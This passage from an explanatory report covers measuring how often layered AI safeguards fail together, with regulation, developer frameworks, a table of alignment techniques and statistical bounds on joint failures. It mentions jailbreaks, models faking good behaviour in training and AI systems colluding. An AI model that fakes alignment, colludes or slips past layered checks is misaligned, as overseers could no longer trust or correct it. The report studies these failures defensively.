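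Some standards define independence by who does the work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software that calls for technical, managerial and financial independence between developers and checkers. Two companies could meet all three conditions and still use the same language model. Ghanem argues that independence must be measured for each pair of roles, because it can no longer be inferred from an organization chart.

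The EU's AI Act requires less. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It states that robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", which can include backups and fail-safe plans. It doesn't mention independence or common causes.

In its non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), interprets redundancy mainly as backups and duplicate infrastructure. One of its examples is a system that helps police detect false reports. The provider runs copies in several data centres so that a fault at one site won't interrupt the service. This protects against outages, but if one copy classifies a genuine report as false, the others will too.

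The law's details could still change how providers interpret this. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. By October 2026, only one of the supporting technical standards had appeared, on quality management. AESIA expects a separate standard, still in development, to become the basis for assessing accuracy and robustness. That standard would be a natural place to require evidence about joint failures.

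### What AI developers offer

AI developers also rely on layers. Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind appeals to defence in depth against misuse of its models, and that OpenAI lists it as a core safety principle.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines the documents in which developers explain how they will manage severe risks. One framework justifies its layered safeguards by stating that "if one layer is compromised, others remain effective". Taken literally, this claims more than independence, because independent layers sometimes fail together. The evaluation scored the framework 10% on whether it showed that its safeguards are sufficient, because the framework gave no specific justification. It recommended that the developer look for evidence that the safeguards are sufficient and publish it. For a layered defence, the most direct evidence would be how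 often attacks get through every layer.

That quantity can be measured. The closest earlier study that Yang found covered a seven-layer defence against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. Phi ranged from 0.30 to 0.75 across 15 pairs of layers. All the layers depended on the same target model, and the attackers adapted to the defences, so these figures may not apply to other stacks. They are still far from zero, and developers make such claims about this kind of system.

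### Seven alignment techniques with shared weaknesses

Developers also combine *alignment techniques*, methods meant to make an AI system behave as people intend. Nobody can yet count how often these techniques would fail together in a very capable system, so Dung and Mai instead asked which conditions could defeat each one. They chose seven techniques:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer.
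- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, using written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker models, and developers use the results to train a stronger model.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find and adjust the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty.
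- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

They then used published research and their own reasoning to judge whether each of seven conditions gave each technique a "non-negligible chance" of failing. The table rearranges their results.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost or loss of performance | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
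| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
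| Checking work isn't much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training leads to dangerous behaviour elsewhere | All except Scientist AI | |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share six of the seven weaknesses, so using both adds little protection against those six. Human feedback shares five of the six. Debate and representation engineering share only the last weakness in the table, and Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. The techniques that fit most easily into current training methods also overlap most.

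These are the judgements of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory. A condition counts equally whether it would defeat a technique 5% or 95% of the time, so nobody can calculate phi or a joint failure rate from the table. The number of shared weaknesses also depends on how the researchers divide the conditions. Splitting "capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly" into two could change every total.

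Worse performance is a different kind of problem from the others because it could lead developers to reject Scientist AI. The layer would then be missing, rather than present and failing together with another layer.

Some of the paper's text also contradicts its table. The table doesn't count faked good behaviour or collusion as weaknesses of iterated amplification, but the text says it may be prone to both. For Scientist AI, the text treats a rise in capabilities as a weakness, while the table marks it as unclear. The discussion implies that representation engineering is safe from bad generalization, but the table and the earlier analysis call this a weakness. If that table entry were changed to match the discussion, debate and representation engineering would share no weaknesses.

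The analysis is still useful as a list of shared causes of failure to investigate. For instance, a safety case that relies on both human feedback and AI feedback should explain what would happen if the model had learned to fake good behaviour before either began.

### How many cases a claim needs

When testers can count joint failures, they can calculate how many cases a claim requires. Suppose both layers never fail together in $n$ independent test cases. If the true joint failure rate were $r$, the chance of such a clean result would be $(1-r)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $r$ that makes this chance 5%:

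$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. A single joint failure raises the number of cases required by more than half.

| Claimed limit on the joint failure rate | Cases needed with no joint failures | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
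| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

Yang's results show that a test with no joint misses supports only a limited claim. In one collection of 129 dangerous actions, no judge missed an action that the rule layer also missed. This supports a joint miss rate of at most about 2.3%, and only for similar actions. Developers had also tuned the rule layer on that collection. In the collection it wasn't designed for, the rule layer and a judge both missed between one and seven of 87 actions, depending on the judge, if referrals to a person count as misses. Seven of 87 is 8%, more than three times the 2.3% limit.

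The cases must also be independent. Suppose the hospital writes 300 dangerous drafts and rewords each one 100 times to reach 30,000. If the results for two versions of the same draft have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for effective votes applies to drafts too. Each group of 100 counts as about two independent drafts, and the whole set as about 600. A clean result would support a limit of roughly 1 in 200, which is much weaker than 1 in 10,000.

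Testers can also go wrong by checking results as they arrive and stopping when the results look good, because the 3/n rule assumes that they chose the number of cases in advance. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a method that lets testers stop at any time, based on imaginary bets that the claim is true.

Suppose the hospital wants to show that its joint miss rate is below 1%. It starts with a score of 1. Each dangerous draft that at least one check catches raises the score by about 0.5%, and each joint miss halves it. If the true rate is 1%, these changes cancel out on average (0.99 × 1.00505 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 1), and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the staff look at it. The hospital can make its claim as soon as the score reaches 20, which takes 595 dangerous drafts if there are no joint misses. Each joint miss adds about 138 drafts to that number.

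Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated 8,000 series of tasks in which the claim was false, and repeated this for six sizes of bet. At most 4.71% of the series produced a false certificate, below the permitted 5%. They also confirmed that a certificate stays in force once issued, even after 340 failures in a row. This is mathematically correct, because the certificate concerns the record up to the moment of issue, but the hospital can't rely on it to detect a later shift.

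None of these limits covers attackers, who can look for exactly the cases that both layers miss.

### What can be claimed without independence

The joint failure rate can never exceed the better layer's failure rate. If the judge misses 100 of 1,000 dangerous drafts, the hospital can claim with 95% confidence that the pair misses less than 12% of them. This limit holds however the layers' failures are related, but it doesn't include any benefit from the second check.

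To give the second check some credit, the hospital has to count joint misses. It can do this by running the judge on the drafts that the rule checker missed, because

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{rule checker misses}) \times P(\text{judge misses} \mid \text{rule checker misses})$$

The joint miss rate always equals the rule checker's miss rate multiplied by the share of its misses that the judge also misses. If the judge misses 46 of the rule checker's 100 misses in a sample of 1,000 drafts, the joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.46 = 4.6%. Allowing for sampling error, the hospital can claim that the true rate is at most about 6%.

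Now suppose it adds a third check that also misses 10%, and measures a joint miss rate of 4.6% for each pair but never tests all three together. All three might miss the same 4.6% of drafts. The safety case should therefore give the third check no credit until someone tests it on the drafts that the first two both miss.

Bhardwaj and colleagues automate this kind of reasoning for larger groups. They had four AI workers, all running the same model, attempt 717 tasks. Four workers can succeed or fail in 16 combinations. A program searches every set of probabilities for those combinations that fits the measurements, allowing for sampling error, and finds the one in which all four succeed least often. At the chosen confidence level, that value is a lower bound on how often all four succeed, whatever the dependence between the workers, provided that the tasks are independent.

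The floor on how often all four workers succeed was 24.55% when calculated from the success rates of single workers and pairs. Adding the rates for groups of three raised it to 41.16%, with no new tasks. All four succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks. Most of the remaining gap comes from sampling error, since exact rates for single workers, pairs and groups of three would have placed the four-worker rate between 52.7% and 53.4%.

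This floor is for a series system, in which every worker must succeed. For redundant layers, the same program could find the highest possible chance that all of them fail. The method is most useful when testers have run components only in small groups. Here, the researchers had results for all four workers on every task. Counting the joint successes would have supported a better floor of about 50%.

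### Why more data doesn't repair a wrong model

An engineer might try to avoid such cautious limits by fitting a statistical model of how failures are related. A common model assumes that one hidden factor, such as the difficulty of a case, explains all the correlation. Bhardwaj and colleagues show how this assumption can go wrong, using three components that each fail 40% of the time. They construct a second situation that matches the model's predictions for every component and every pair. The failure rates in the table follow from their figures.

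| | Fitted model | Constructed situation |
|---|---|---|
| Each component fails | 40% | 40% |
| Any given pair both fail | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| All three fail | 20.4% | 26.5% |
| All three succeed | 39.2% | 33.0% |

In the constructed situation, whenever two components fail, the third fails too. The model wrongly predicts that the third component catches some of those cases, and no amount of data on single components and pairs could reveal the error.

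Collecting more of the same data makes the problem worse. The researchers repeatedly drew samples from the constructed situation and used the model to calculate a 95% lower limit on the chance that all three succeed. The limit was valid in 36% of trials with 250 cases, but in only 1% with 2,000 cases. A larger sample moves the limit closer to the model's estimate of 39.2%, which is above the true value of 33.0%. When the hidden-factor model was correct, its limits were valid in 94% to 96% of trials. The cautious method's limits were valid in every trial of both situations.

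Chen's results for 67 language models suggest that real systems can behave similarly. A statistical model fitted to the language models' pairwise correlations predicted less than half of their joint failures on mathematics problems. Testing more problems would have reduced the uncertainty in that prediction without correcting the error. Observing all the layers on the same cases would avoid this error, as would using a method that allows for every pattern of joint failure consistent with the data.

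### Rewriting a weak claim

The hospital's safety case might originally have contained this claim:

> The rule checker and the LLM judge are independent safeguards. Each catches 90% of dangerous drafts, so together they catch 99%.

Suppose its pharmacists then reread 50,000 randomly chosen drafts from the adult wards, including those that the checks had passed. They find 1,000 dangerous drafts, of which both checks had passed 46. They also test some changed conditions. With these invented results, the hospital could write:

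> On the adult wards, the rule checker and the judge together miss at most 6% of dangerous drafts, with 95% confidence. Both missed 46 of the 1,000 dangerous drafts that pharmacists found in a random sample. This claim does not assume that the checks fail independently. Both use the same table of maximum doses, read the same draft and follow the same dosing policy, so an error in any of these could make both fail. We tested three changes. With unfamiliar wording, both checks missed 9 of 200 dangerous drafts. With doses per kilogram of body weight, they missed 50 of 200, so the claim excludes the children's ward, where a pharmacist reads every draft. When a maximum dose had fallen but the table was out of date, they missed all 40. The claim therefore applies only while the table is current, and a pharmacist checks the table against the guidelines every week. We will measure the joint miss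 rate again before changing the assistant, either check or the draft templates, before opening the assistant to another ward, and if staff find a joint miss with a cause not listed here.

The new claim allows six times as many joint misses, but the hospital can defend it. A manager can also use it to decide what to do next. For example, the result for doses per kilogram shows that opening the children's ward without a pharmacist would be dangerous.

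The 46 joint misses were six per cent of the dangerous drafts, but only about one in every 1,000 of all the drafts that the pharmacists reread. A safety case should give both figures, because the first measures how often the checks fail together on a dangerous draft and the second measures how often nurses see one.

Such a review of 50,000 drafts would take nearly 1,700 hours at two minutes a draft. The hospital could save time by planting errors in safe drafts, but the judge may find planted errors easier to catch than the assistant's own. Ghanem suggests comparing the two with a *coincident-failure ratio*, the checker's miss rate on the writer's own mistakes divided by its miss rate on mistakes planted independently. If the judge misses 25% of the assistant's errors and 10% of planted ones, the ratio is 2.5. The judge may share the assistant's blind spots, or the planted errors may be more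 obvious. Either way, the hospital shouldn't use the 10% figure in its safety case.

Ghanem also lists six things that AI components can share, which could help the hospital to find common causes:

- training data
- an underlying model
- a training process or vendor
- tools, prompts and document sources
- a method of checking
- the standard against which they check an answer

The last is the easiest to overlook. A test that uses the dosing policy to decide which drafts are dangerous can't reveal an error in the policy, so a pharmacist has to review the policy separately.

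The hospital should also record when a check returns no verdict. Bhardwaj and colleagues put such cases in a separate category because counting them as successes or failures would distort the results. Leaving them out can also bias the results. In one of their smaller experiments, a model gave no usable response on 1,365 of 2,000 tasks, and the researchers warn that it might have failed many of those tasks anyway.

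Finally, a service can switch model versions without warning, as it did in Yang's test, and the hospital won't know to measure again unless someone notices the change. The hospital therefore needs to log which version answered each request and compare it with the version named in the safety case.
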